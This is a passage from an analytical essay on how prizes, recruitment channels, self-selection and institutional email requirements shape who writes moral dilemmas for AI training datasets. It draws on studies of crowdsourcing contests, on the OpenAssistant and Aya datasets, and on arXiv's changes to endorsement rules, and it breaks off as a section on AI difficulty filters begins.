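Real translations were also about a third of a point better when the prize was larger. Liu and colleagues compared translations by the same person for different prizes and found no difference in quality, so the improvement came from better translators choosing the better-paid tasks. This comparison could draw only on the 43% of people submitting real translations who had entered more than one task. For programming, the larger prize brought more entries but no significant gain in quality.

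The effect on who enters should carry over to dilemmas, because it depends on how people choose to spend their time. Few people would object to attracting more accurate translators, but a "better" writer of dilemmas is someone whose work the judges prefer. If a higher fee improves a dataset mainly by attracting such writers, it also changes whose moral judgments the dataset contains.

As a prize grows, raising it by the same amount may also attract fewer additional people. In *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions*, DiPalantino and Vojnovic derive a logarithmic relationship between rewards and participation, so each doubling of the reward adds about the same number of entrants. Their model fitted data from Taskcn better when they looked only at more experienced users.

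Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when a strong entry arrives early. In 80 of the translation tasks, they posed as an ordinary user and submitted an excellent translation that later entrants could read. The real translations that followed scored about 0.6 points lower than those in the other tasks. Good translators tended to stay away, and those who entered produced worse work than they did in other tasks. The number of worthless entries hardly changed.

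That result depends on the contest having a single prize. Publishing good examples during the contest should discourage fewer people if each item earns a fixed fee, though people could still copy the examples. In the Taskcn experiment, the worthless entries improved slightly when an excellent translation was visible, and Liu and colleagues think copying was the likely reason.

### What happens when there are more rivals?

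The all-pay model predicts that as a contest grows, most people will try less hard and the most able will try harder. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) looked for such effects on TopCoder, where programmers solve problems against the clock. TopCoder divides entrants into groups of up to 20 who compete directly. The groups differ in size for mundane reasons, such as people registering but not turning up, so the researchers could compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem. Their data cover 9,661 contests.

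Each additional competitor lowered the average score by 4.6 points, from a mean of 283. The best score in the group barely moved, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone with an excellent solution. This benefit of larger groups was stronger for problems that combined several fields, such as geometry and graph theory, and had no standard method. An additional competitor raised the best score by about 2 points on those problems but lowered it by about 5 on problems from a single field.

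For a dataset, a group's combined output matters more than its best score. If each added competitor lowers the average score by 4.6 points, the average falls from about 299 in a group of 15 to 276 in a group of 20. The group's total still rises by almost a quarter because five more people are contributing. If dilemmas worked the same way, an organiser would collect more good material by letting more people in, even though each person did slightly worse.

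Individual results vary widely around the averages. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 programmers in 755 TopCoder contests that assigned competitors to groups at random. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better, as the theory predicts.

A rank-order contest for dilemmas could have the same effect, provided that entrants roughly know how they compare with their rivals. Programmers on TopCoder could see their rivals' skill ratings, and a computer scored their work. A first-time writer of moral dilemmas has no rating and may badly misjudge their chances. Overconfident people would keep trying in a large contest when the model predicts they would give up, and capable but modest people would drop out too early.

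A flat fee should avoid most of this, but people also compete for status. Most of the TopCoder contests offered no money, and Boudreau and colleagues found that each additional competitor in those contests lowered the average score by 5.7 points, much the same as in the full set. The programmers were competing for rank and a public rating, which some employers looked at. Publishing a league table of contributors to a dilemma contest could therefore bring back the discouragement that a flat fee is meant to avoid. Giving a certificate to everyone whose work passes is less likely to do so.

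### Do prizes make people more original?

A contributor who has written one successful dilemma can write another on a new subject or change the details of the first. Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied a similar choice in online contests for company logos. A typical contest attracted about 35 designers and 100 designs, and paid the winner a few hundred dollars. During the contest, the client rated designs from one to five stars, which showed designers how they were doing. Gross used image-comparison software to measure how much each new design differed from the designer's earlier ones.

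Without strong competition, success made designers repeat themselves. Designers with a top rating submitted work more than twice as similar to their own earlier designs as designers with only low ratings did, and their next design after a first five-star rating was nearly a copy. A strong rival reduced this effect by half or more. Designs were most original when a designer faced one rival of similar quality and had roughly an even chance of winning. When competition was heavy, designers stopped submitting altogether.

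Gross compared designers' responses to ratings they had already seen with their responses to ratings the client had not yet given. The delay before clients gave ratings was close to random, which makes it more likely that the competition itself caused the change. Gross also asked professional designers to judge the five-star designs on a finer scale. They liked the original ones better on average but disagreed more about them, so submitting an original design was riskier.

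This is worrying for a contest that pays a flat fee. A contributor who learns that their dilemma about a dishonest reference passed review has good reason to write another about references, and no competition pushes them to try something riskier. This incentive exists even without an objective score, as long as contributors get the verdict before writing their next entry. Withholding verdicts until the deadline would remove the temptation to copy a known success, but it would also stop honest contributors from learning what the reviewers want.

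How an organiser divides the prize money can also matter. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, randomly assigned participants in an innovation contest at a large life sciences company to compete for either a single prize or ten prizes that declined in value. Both groups had the same number of participants and the same total prize money. The single prize led to significantly more novel work without reducing average output. Teams produced more output when there was one prize.

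Contestants have more reason to gamble on an unusual idea when only first place wins than when the top ten do, because a solid, familiar idea can make the top ten. A flat fee encourages safe ideas even more than ten prizes do, and Microsoft's higher rate only partly corrects this. A large prize for the most original dilemma would correct it more, but it would also push contributors towards whatever the judges find surprising, and a moral problem can be important without being surprising.

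Laboratory experiments on creativity have had mixed results. Gross describes one by Erat and Gneezy (2016) in which competition reduced people's creativity in making up puzzles. Charness and Grieco (2018) found that strong incentives increased creativity on tasks with a defined goal but had no effect on open-ended ones. Bradler and colleagues (2018) found that a tournament increased people's creative output when they thought of uses for everyday objects, though it is unclear whether the ideas were more original or there were just more of them. Writing a dilemma is closer to the open-ended tasks, so prizes may help less than the logo and biotechnology results suggest.

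In the first two of these experiments, judges scored creativity without a shared definition and often disagreed. Judges of moral writing could easily have the same problem. The Taskcn raters, who had training and a clearer task, agreed much more closely.

### Can money change what people say?

For a dataset of values, it matters whether payment changes which opinions people express, as well as how many. Experiments on typos and software can't show whether payment changes which opinions people express, because the worker's opinion doesn't affect the result of those tasks.

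*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* tested social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk workers making judgments. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting how other workers would answer. This method is appealing when there is no answer key to base pay on, but it rewards people for guessing what is popular, so a contributor who thinks most people are wrong about a dilemma would earn more by giving the majority's answer than their own.

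Researchers who pay people to work with AI seldom examine the effects of payment. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which crowd workers made decisions with AI help. Of these studies, 52 offered bonuses. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb, and only 12 of the 97 studies discussed how incentives might have affected the results. Among the few that varied the reward, one found that it changed how much people over-relied on the AI, while another found that higher stakes did not change people's trust in a model. The review excluded studies in which people helped to improve a model or created something with one, so it does not show how organisers of dataset contests set their fees.

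A higher fee may attract people with different values, as it attracted better translators on Taskcn, and it may also change what the same people write. An experiment on moral writing would need to separate these effects. It could isolate the second by telling workers their bonus only after they accept the task, as the proofreading experiment did.

An organiser could likewise recruit a few hundred people on identical terms, then randomly offer them either a fixed payment or a fee for each dilemma that passes review. If those paid per dilemma chose different subjects or gave more conventional answers, the payment rule would be the cause. The organiser could also ask everyone privately, with no money at stake, which answer they believed, to find out how many had written for the judges. To measure the first effect, the organiser would advertise different fees to randomly chosen groups and compare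 the people who signed up.

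## Who contributes when people choose to take part?

As with the philosophers and nurses, small differences in who enters and how much they write can multiply. If the groups also hold different values, the answer key becomes lopsided too. Take Dana, the baker whose employee wants a reference that leaves out his labelling mistakes. Suppose 2,000 people are eligible to write dilemmas like hers, and half of them usually put honesty first while the other half put loyalty first. Of the honesty group, 6% enter and get five dilemmas each past the reviewers. Of the loyalty group, 3% enter and get two each past them. If all the contributors write answer keys that follow their own priorities, these invented figures produce the following dataset:

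| | Honesty first | Loyalty first | Share for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Contributors | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Accepted dilemmas | 300 | 60 | 83% |

A model that always chose loyalty would match the views of half the eligible people but get only a sixth of the dilemmas right. Contributors split two to one, so counting them would understate the imbalance.

A demographic audit could miss the problem. If the two groups had the same mix of ages, genders and nationalities, the contributors would match the eligible population on those traits, and reweighting the data by them would change nothing. To find the imbalance, the organiser would have to ask both the people who entered and the people who stayed away about their values.

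### Do different rewards attract different values?

Hsieh and Kocielnik (2016), in *You Get Who You Pay for*, paid US workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to answer questions about their values and background. They offered an optional second task only afterward, so they knew the values of both the people who took it and those who turned it down.

Hsieh and Kocielnik measured values with a 21-item questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each item is a short portrait, such as a woman who likes taking risks and is always looking for adventures, and people rate how well it fits them. Because some people give high ratings to everything, Hsieh and Kocielnik subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. They were mainly interested in two groups of values, "openness to change" (independence and new experiences) and "self-transcendence" (concern for other people's welfare).

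The second task was to list unusual uses for a quarter, the 25-cent coin. In the first experiment, some workers chose between 25 cents and a one-in-100 chance of $25. Others chose between keeping 25 cents and having the researchers donate it to charity. The table shows the average values of the 165 people who finished.

| Reward chosen | People | Openness to change | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|
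| Lottery | 30 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Fixed pay instead of the lottery | 53 | −0.05 | 0.77 |
| Charity | 27 | 0.18 | 1.06 |
| Fixed pay instead of charity | 55 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The lottery appealed to people who valued openness, and the donation appealed to people who valued helping others. Some workers' explanations had more to do with their circumstances than their values. One worker turned down the charity option "Because I need every penny I can make right now", although workers who chose charity and those who kept the money reported almost the same average income.

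Nearly all these people had agreed to do the task before they saw the rewards, so the experiment measured only which reward they preferred. A second experiment tested whether a reward made people take part, with 817 new workers and a brick in place of the coin. Each worker could accept or decline one offer, which was no reward, fixed pay, a lottery ticket or a donation. The pay, ticket and donation were each worth either 5 or 25 cents.

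Fixed pay attracted the most people, followed by the lottery. Fewer people took part for a donation than for no reward. When the reward was a lottery ticket, each extra point of openness multiplied the odds of taking part by 1.4. When it was a donation, each extra point of self-transcendence multiplied them by about 1.7.

Openness raised the odds of taking part by about as much with no reward as with the lottery, probably because brainstorming appeals to people who like new ideas. This weakens the lottery result, since the lottery may not have attracted those people but only failed to put them off. Hsieh and Kocielnik also fitted a separate statistical model for each reward, which does not directly test whether a value mattered more under one reward than under another.

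Age and gender did not reliably predict which reward people would respond to. In the first experiment, people who chose charity were about eight years older on average than those who kept the money, and more of them were women. This pattern did not recur in the second experiment, but the link between self-transcendence and donations appeared in both.

Effort also varied with the reward. Workers had to list five uses and could list up to ten. In the second experiment, those who received 25 cents offered 37% fewer optional ideas than those who received nothing. The pay may have attracted people with less interest in the task, or made the same people less generous with their time. In either case, a contest organiser would get more contributors who do just enough to pass.

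A contest is closer to the lottery than to the fixed payment, because entrants may earn nothing. Contests may therefore attract more people who value novelty, and fewer who value security and tradition, than hourly annotation does. Someone who values tradition might write about a son who owes his parents obedience, and side with the parents. No one has tested whether contests for moral data attract fewer such people. The comparison with the lottery is also imperfect, because the workers knew their odds and could not improve them.

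Hsieh and Kocielnik suggest offering a choice of rewards to attract a wider range of people. A dilemma contest could let contributors donate their fee to charity. Few people took part for a donation alone, so the organiser should keep cash as an option.

An organiser could also use the same method by asking everyone who registers to answer a short values questionnaire and a few standard dilemmas before they learn what the contest pays. Comparing those who went on to submit with those who didn't would show whether people with certain values were more likely to submit. To include people who never registered, the organiser would need to ask the same questions of a random sample of everyone eligible.

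### Who volunteers for points?

Some information has been published about the contributors to two large open datasets. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, then rated and ranked the replies. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which volunteers wrote and edited requests to an AI, with suitable answers, in their own languages. Both projects rewarded contributors with points and places on public leaderboards. Both show who may come forward when almost anyone can contribute, although neither was a contest for moral dilemmas.

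| | OpenAssistant | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| People | Over 13,500 volunteers | 2,997 registered users in 119 countries |
| Size | 161,443 messages | 204,114 requests with answers |
| Languages | 35 | 65 |
| Men | 89.1% | 68.1% |
| Age | Median 26 | More than two-thirds aged 18 to 35 |
| Source of gender and age figures | Survey with 270 replies | Registration form |

The OpenAssistant figures for gender and age are uncertain, although Kilcher and colleagues present them as facts about the annotators. The figures appear to come from a survey that the team announced on the project's Discord chat server, which drew 270 replies, or about 2% of the volunteers. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the announcement. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that the survey favoured Discord users and that active contributors were more likely to reply. It would be surprising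 if most volunteers were women, but the true share of men could easily be several points higher or lower than reported.

Even a very uneven gender balance may change the answers only slightly. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men would give a particular answer to a dilemma. An evenly mixed group would give it 55% of the time, and a group that was 89% male about 51% of the time. The shift of about four points is the excess of men over an even split (39 points) multiplied by the difference between men and women (10 points), so the skew matters most for questions that divide men and women sharply. It could also affect which questions people think of asking.

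Publicity had a clearer effect than age or gender. OpenAssistant reports that 45% of its messages are in English and 27% are in Spanish. Kilcher and colleagues attribute this to the project's origins in an English-speaking community of programmers and its later promotion by well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. The dataset has more messages in Basque (947) than in Arabic (666). An organiser who announces a dilemma contest through a few universities or online personalities could get a similarly uneven mix of contributors without excluding anyone.

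Cohere For AI, which ran the Aya project, asked contributors to concentrate on languages other than English, and only 2% of the examples are in English. Malagasy has the most examples, with 14,597. Asian languages account for 58.8% of contributions and African languages for 27.4%. The organisers had planned for 101 languages but dropped any with fewer than 50 contributions. They added Wolof, which was not on the original list, because enough people wrote in it.

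Singh and colleagues say their unpaid volunteers cared about community, identity and social justice. These motives affected the data. The volunteer who led the work in Telugu, a language of southern India, told a newspaper that the team had included as many *Sathakams*, a traditional form of poetry, as it could find. Someone writing for a fee might have chosen whatever was quickest to write. This is an anecdote about one language, but it shows how the people a project attracts can shape its content without breaking any rules.

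The points may have shaped the content too. Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced a score that took account of quality, along with guidelines that urged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers became markedly longer afterwards. There was no comparison group, so something else could have caused part of the change, but contributors seem to have written what the organisers said they wanted. If the organisers of a dilemma contest said they preferred long justifications, contributors would probably write them even when they had little more to say.

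Practical obstacles kept some people from taking part and left others without a reward. At first, Aya users could sign in only with a Discord account. Discord was unavailable or little used in some countries, so the team added Google accounts. The organisers mailed gifts to thank committed volunteers but could not get the gifts to Somalia, Yemen or Palestine. Shipping one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294. A contest that pays cash could also leave some entrants without a reward if they can't use its payment service.

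### How much comes from a few people?

A long list of contributors can make a dataset seem more varied than it is. Suppose 100 people write dilemmas for a dataset. If five of them write 100 each and the other 95 write two each, those five supply 500 of the 690 dilemmas, or 72%.

One way to measure this concentration is to square each person's share of the dataset, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. When everybody contributes equally, the result is the number of contributors. Here it is about 9, so the work is as concentrated as if nine people had shared it equally. If the organiser limited everyone to ten dilemmas, the figure would rise to about 65, but the dataset would shrink from 690 dilemmas to 240. The Microsoft contest has no such limit and gives prolific writers a reason to continue.

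The number of contributors to Aya varies greatly by language. Singh and colleagues report a median of 15 per language, but 12 languages had no more than five, including Zulu and Sindhi, which had one each. English had 130, of whom 95 spoke it as a second language. A developer who wanted to know how Zulu speakers think about a moral question could learn only one speaker's view from the Zulu examples.

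A prolific contributor can also repeat a mistake thousands of times. One Aya volunteer made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, almost 2% of the final dataset, by splitting passages of text in two and entering the first half as the request and the second as the answer. The volunteer seems to have misunderstood the task. In a dataset of dilemmas, a contributor might similarly resolve every conflict in favour of the family, and reviewers reading one entry at a time would have no reason to question this.

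Kilcher and colleagues observe that a small number of "power users" wrote a significant proportion of the OpenAssistant data. They show the distribution in a chart but give no percentage in the text. Other researchers could calculate one, because the public dataset labels each message with an anonymous code for its author. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represent the values and interests of the most active contributors, though they did not measure those values.

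The project's rules may have limited the effect of personal opinions. The guidelines told contributors to answer requests for the assistant's view with at least two common viewpoints, without endorsing them as the assistant's own. They also told people who ranked replies to ignore their own beliefs. A dilemma contest asks contributors for the answer they think is right, so the opinions of its most active writers would probably have more influence.

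As with EthicsNet, fewer people probably contributed to Aya than signed up. The data card for Cohere For AI's *Aya Dataset* offers background information on "each annotator", but there are only 1,456 records for the 2,997 registered users. If the records are complete, about half the registered users contributed nothing to the final dataset. Many contributors wrote only one or two examples.

### Can demographics stand in for values?

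Each Aya record gives a contributor's age range, gender, country and languages, and a code that also appears on their examples. Researchers could therefore check whether older contributors write about different subjects from younger ones. They can't do this with OpenAssistant's survey, because the release has no information on age or gender to connect the survey to the messages. Neither project published anything on contributors' moral, religious or political views.

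The laboratories that trained early AI assistants collected similar information about the people they paid. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the 19 who answered a voluntary survey were mostly under 35 and came mainly from the United States and Southeast Asia. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), 54% of the people who judged answers from DeepMind's assistant Sparrow were women and 81% were white. All of them lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language.

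The Sparrow group was far better balanced by gender than OpenAssistant's volunteers seem to have been, but it came from a single country. Deliberate recruitment can broaden a group without making it representative. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited people from diverse backgrounds, but its sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

On the Moral Machine website, visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. The project is unusual because its creators recorded both the traits and the moral choices of a very large self-selected crowd. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Nearly half a million visitors also answered optional questions about themselves. These respondents were mostly male, college-educated, and in their twenties or thirties.

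Awad and colleagues found that age, gender, education, income, politics and religion had only small effects on whom people chose to spare. Differences between groups of countries were clearer. For example, the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. For dilemmas like these, an organiser who can balance only one trait should probably choose country over gender.

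The comparison covers only people who visited the site and answered the questions. A 25-year-old man who chooses to answer questions about whom a car should hit may think differently from one who would never visit such a site, and data from visitors cannot show that difference. The visitors also responded to scenarios that the researchers had designed, whereas people in a dilemma contest choose their own subjects. A trait that hardly changes people's answers could therefore still change which questions they ask. For example, a retired woman is more likely than a male student to ask when a daughter may put her father in a care home, even if the two would agree on the answer.

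## What does an institutional email requirement change?

Microsoft Research Asia accepted contest entries only from organisational email addresses, so a retired woman who wanted to write about moving her father into a care home could not have entered from a personal account. Nobody has run the same dilemma contest with and without such a rule. The closest evidence comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. For years, a university address was enough for a newcomer to post there, but arXiv ended that policy in January 2026.

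### What can an email address prove?

A site checks an institutional email address by sending it a link. Someone who clicks the link can evidently read mail at that institution's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. An organiser might use this check to tie each account to a real person, limit duplicate accounts, find people with expertise, or keep the contest within a particular community.

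An institutional email requirement ties accounts to people fairly well. A university knows who holds each mailbox, and academics who submit rubbish under their own names risk looking foolish. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls that the site originally ran on "reputational risk" of this kind. But a contest that pays its contributors will usually have to identify them anyway, so it could wait until payment and ask only the people whose work it accepts.

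The check also makes duplicate accounts harder to open, because most people have only one or two work or university addresses but can easily create a dozen free ones. It doesn't stop people who own a domain, which costs a few dollars a year and allows unlimited addresses. In the Microsoft contest, duplicates would bring little benefit, since no public rule limits how many dilemmas one person can sell, although a second account might help someone hide that they had written ten similar dilemmas. If the organiser capped each person's contributions, duplicates would become a serious problem.

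An institutional email address is a poor test of expertise, because a first-year chemistry student has one and a retired judge may not. Greg Morrisett, who oversaw arXiv at Cornell University, told Jones (2026) in the interview *ArXiv Grows Up* that people sometimes submit papers they wrongly believe solve a famous problem, and that some of these people have university affiliations.

An institutional email address is most reliable as evidence that its holder belongs to an institution. An organiser who wants to hear only from academics can therefore use it as an easy and fairly accurate filter.

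### Whom does the gate leave out?

UNESCO's *Number of students in higher education more than doubled in 20 years*, a press release from May 2026, indicates roughly how many people a university-only rule would admit. In 2024 the world had 269 million higher education students, equal to 43% of the student-age population. That percentage was 80% in Western Europe and Northern America, 59% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 37% in the Arab States, 30% in South and West Asia, and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. Among refugees it was 9% in 2025.

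These percentages make university attendance sound more common than it is. Our World in Data's *Gross enrollment ratio in tertiary education* (2025) explains that the ratio divides the number of students of all ages by the number of people in a single five-year age group. The world has roughly 5.7 billion adults, so the 269 million students are fewer than one in twenty. University staff would add to the total, but there are far fewer of them. The Microsoft challenge site specifically welcomes graduate and doctoral students, who are a minority of all students.

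Other groups are harder to count. Independent scholars have no institution to keep a list of them, some retired academics lose their addresses, and some working academics use personal accounts because their university's email is unreliable. UNESCO's figures also don't show how many students have a university address.

The written rule covers organisations other than universities, such as hospitals, law firms, charities and bakeries. Microsoft Research Asia invites practitioners on its event page, but states there that the challenge site has the final word on eligibility. Everyone listed by role on the challenge site is an academic. The table compares what the wording allows with what would probably happen.

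| Person | Under the written rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student in ethics | Qualifies | Enters without difficulty |
| Hospital nurse | Qualifies with a hospital address | May assume the contest is for academics |
| Owner of a small bakery | Qualifies with the bakery's own domain | May fail the eligibility review |
| Retired professor | Depends on whether the university kept the account open | Uncertain |
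| Shop worker whose employer provides no email | Does not qualify | Stays out |
| Person caring for a parent full-time | Does not qualify | Stays out |

Dana, the baker in the invented dilemma about a reference, would have to buy a domain before she could submit her own story.

How much an institutional email requirement changes the dataset depends on how many of the people it excludes would otherwise have entered. Suppose reviewers would accept 100 dilemmas without the requirement. If the organiser advertised only through universities, excluded people might write five of them, so the requirement would remove little. If a nurses' union also promoted the contest, excluded people might write 40. Dropping the requirement without advertising more widely could therefore make almost no difference.

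### Do educated people make different moral judgments?

The best-known study of this question is the 1993 paper *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, in which Haidt, Koller and Dias told 360 people stories about acts that were offensive but hurt nobody. In one, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. In another, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. The participants were adults and children of high and low social status in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre.

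Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, considered them morally wrong. Responses differed more by class than by city. Haidt later wrote in *The Righteous Mind* that the Philadelphia students were the only group of the study's twelve in which a majority (73%) tolerated the act in the most shocking story.

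An institutional email requirement would admit the students and exclude many of the other participants. But the researchers had chosen stories likely to divide people, and each group had only about 30 members. All the groups condemned a girl who pushed a boy off a swing. The study also can't separate the effects of education and income, since the high-status participants had more of both.

Larger surveys find more modest differences. Schwartz, the psychologist whose questionnaire Hsieh and Kocielnik used, analysed the European Social Survey and found that people with more years of education valued independence more, and tradition and conformity less. The correlations were around 0.2 in size, so education accounts for about 4% of the variation in each value.

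A correlation of that size can still matter if an email requirement selects strongly for education. Suppose contributors average 1.5 standard deviations more education than the public, roughly the gap between an average adult and a graduate student. Their average score for tradition would be about 0.3 standard deviations lower (0.2 × 1.5), and about 62% of the public would value tradition more than the average contributor. This assumes that the relationship is linear and that the European pattern holds elsewhere.

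Education made little difference to Moral Machine visitors' choices, so an institutional email requirement would probably change answers most in dilemmas about family duty, sexuality, religion or respect, and least in those where someone would clearly get hurt. None of this research shows whether education affects which dilemmas people think to write.

### Why did arXiv stop relying on university addresses?

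Until 21 January 2026, a first-time author on arXiv needed only an email address from a reputable academic or research institution to submit (Jones, 2026). Now an established author in the same field has to endorse them. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, attributed the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions, a large fraction of them AI-generated. He said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. The research institute Data & Society reports that arXiv's rejection rates had climbed sharply since 2023, primarily because of new submitters.

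Under arXiv's rules for mathematics, described in *Math Endorsement*, authors may still receive automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. An address alone now only speeds up the process. The change mainly affected newcomers at universities, because people outside them already needed someone to vouch for them.

In May, Morrisett told Jones that the change "seems to have reduced the numbers we're rejecting" and had prompted only a handful of complaints. He gave no figures, and submissions kept rising. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, along with almost 9,000 support tickets.

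On 1 October arXiv began limiting everyone, including established authors, to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that "a relatively small proportion of authors" were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. An endorser approves a person once, before their first paper in a field, and has no control over how many they submit afterwards.

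According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October. At two papers each, that would take at least 21,000 submitters. The total might have been higher without the cap, so one month's figure isn't enough to tell whether the cap worked.

ArXiv doesn't collect moral judgments or pay its authors, so its experience applies only partly to dilemma contests. But the weakness of its email check probably applies to them too. An institutional address became less informative once its holder could produce a plausible paper in minutes. A student can produce a plausible dilemma even faster, and would be more tempted to do so if the contest paid cash.

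### Is cheaper review worth the lost dilemmas?

An institutional email requirement can save money even if it lets some bad entries through, as long as people with institutional addresses submit better work on average. Suppose they submit 1,000 dilemmas, of which 100 are good, and everyone else submits another 1,000, of which 40 are good. If each dilemma costs RMB 50 to review, finding a good one costs RMB 500 in the first group and RMB 1,250 in the second. Excluding the second group saves RMB 50,000 and loses 40 good dilemmas.

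These figures are invented, but an organiser could estimate real ones by admitting a random sample of people without institutional addresses. It is harder to find out what the 40 missing dilemmas are about. If they resemble the other 100, the organiser can manage without them. If they include all the good ones about night shifts, home care and debts to relatives, the email requirement has removed those subjects from the dataset. The organiser will see the saving in the accounts but never the missing dilemmas.

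Another reason to require an institutional email is accountability. Someone who could be embarrassed at work may hesitate to copy a dilemma or present an invented case as real. The same risk could also discourage honest people from writing about their own workplace. A junior doctor, for example, might not want to use a hospital account to describe a consultant's mistake.

### Whose judgment is the contest collecting?

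Whether it is acceptable to leave people out depends on what the contributors are supposed to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose preferences developers use in reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF). Coyne writes about workers who judge a model's answers, but the distinction is also useful for thinking about people who write dilemmas.

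In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, contributors give the answers the designers would have given if they had the time. The designers can choose people who think like them and overrule anyone who doesn't. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, testing how often applicants agreed with its researchers and using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. Requiring an academic email address makes sense here if academics tend to share the designers' views. But an agreement test measures shared views directly, so an organiser who has one gains little from checking email addresses.

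The second role is to provide evidence. If a dilemma has a right answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion, the organiser should look for people who are good at finding it. Requiring an institutional email is defensible if academic training helps. But Coyne also draws on standpoint epistemology, which holds that what people can know depends on their social position, and notes that often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. A nurse may see a harm in a hospital's rules that a philosopher misses. If the organiser instead wants evidence of what a community believes, it needs a representative group, or people unusually good at judging what others think.

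In the third role, contributors have authority. The designers have a reason to act on their decisions because of who made them, even if the designers think the decisions are wrong. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Its members must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers probably have to consent to their authority. An institutional email requirement rules this out, but so does open entry, because the contributors would still be volunteers who happened to hear about the contest and would have no more right to speak for the public than a group of academics.

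Which role fits depends on the question. Coyne argues that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, extension or authority can be appropriate but evidence cannot. Dana's dilemma looks like such a case. Someone could reasonably defend the email requirement if they believe the dilemma has a right answer and that academics are better than bakers at finding it, but anyone who rejects either belief has less reason to. The organiser could still say openly that the answer key reflects its own judgment, and choose contributors accordingly.

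Microsoft Research Asia's rules mix these ideas. The references to universal values and the panel of academic experts suggest that the company wants evidence about right answers. But it also calls the result a "global values dataset", which could give the impression that the world's people had a say. Coyne calls it misattribution when a project's public description doesn't match how it chooses and uses its contributors. The contributors may then seem partly responsible for a model's behaviour even though the designers kept control. A label such as "dilemmas from people with organisational addresses, selected by academics" would avoid this.

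### What could replace the email address?

Each alternative does some of the gate's jobs better than others.

| Method | What it establishes | Main cost | Who may still miss out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | That each account belongs to a different person | Contributors' privacy | People without documents |
| Vouching | That an insider considers the person genuine | Insiders' time | People who know no insiders |
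| Community partner | That the person belongs to a group the organiser wants to hear from | Staff time and fees for the partner | People outside the partner's network |
| Quotas | That the group is balanced on chosen traits | Recruitment | People who differ in ways nobody counted |
| Closer review of newcomers | That the work itself is good | Reviewers' time | Few people, if reviewers can keep up |

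Vouching transfers the work of checking to other people, who may set stricter rules than the organiser would. Monperrus, a computer scientist who receives many requests to endorse arXiv authors, starts a three-step procedure by asking for a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity, so a researcher without one fails immediately. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes disclosing a disability to arXiv, asking for an accommodation and being told "we cannot make exceptions", though this is one person's account. A contest that relied on vouching would need another way to admit people with no contacts.

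The letter proposes letting such authors submit provisionally, with arXiv's staff reviewing the work. ArXiv already adjusts its checks to an author's record once they are allowed to submit. According to Sigurðsson in CERN Courier, papers by established authors usually pass unless something raises a concern, and papers by new authors get a closer look.

A dilemma contest could use the same principle to admit more people. Anyone could submit one dilemma, and only those whose first was accepted could submit more. The nurse with a single case she has thought about for years could still enter it. The person with 36 machine drafts for every careful entry would have to stop after the first unless they opened 35 more accounts, so the organiser would also need an identity check. A phone number or a payment account might be enough, and many more people have those than have a university address.

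A community partner, such as a carers' association, could establish eligibility by confirming that people are members, and could also tell them about the contest. Changing the email rule would not publicise the contest. However, the organiser would depend on the association's choice of whom to invite, and its most active members may have unusual views. Using several partners with different politics would reduce that risk.

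Quotas come closest to what Coyne's authority model requires, unless volunteers fill them. To approach a real cross-section, the organiser would have to invite people at random, pay them for their time whether or not their dilemmas passed, and help those who found writing difficult. It would also have to keep participants' answers even when its experts disagreed.

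## What happens to dilemmas when AI models must fail them?

The experts in the Microsoft contest judged only dilemmas that had passed a difficulty filter, a rule that accepts a question only if current AI models fail to give the contributor's answer. Organisers use such filters to avoid paying for questions that models can already handle. But a filter also changes which answers end up in the dataset, even if every contributor is honest. Nobody has published results from a difficulty filter in a contest for moral dilemmas, so the evidence below comes from contests for academic questions and other AI failures. The worked examples use invented figures.

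### How does the filter decide?

A difficulty filter has four steps:

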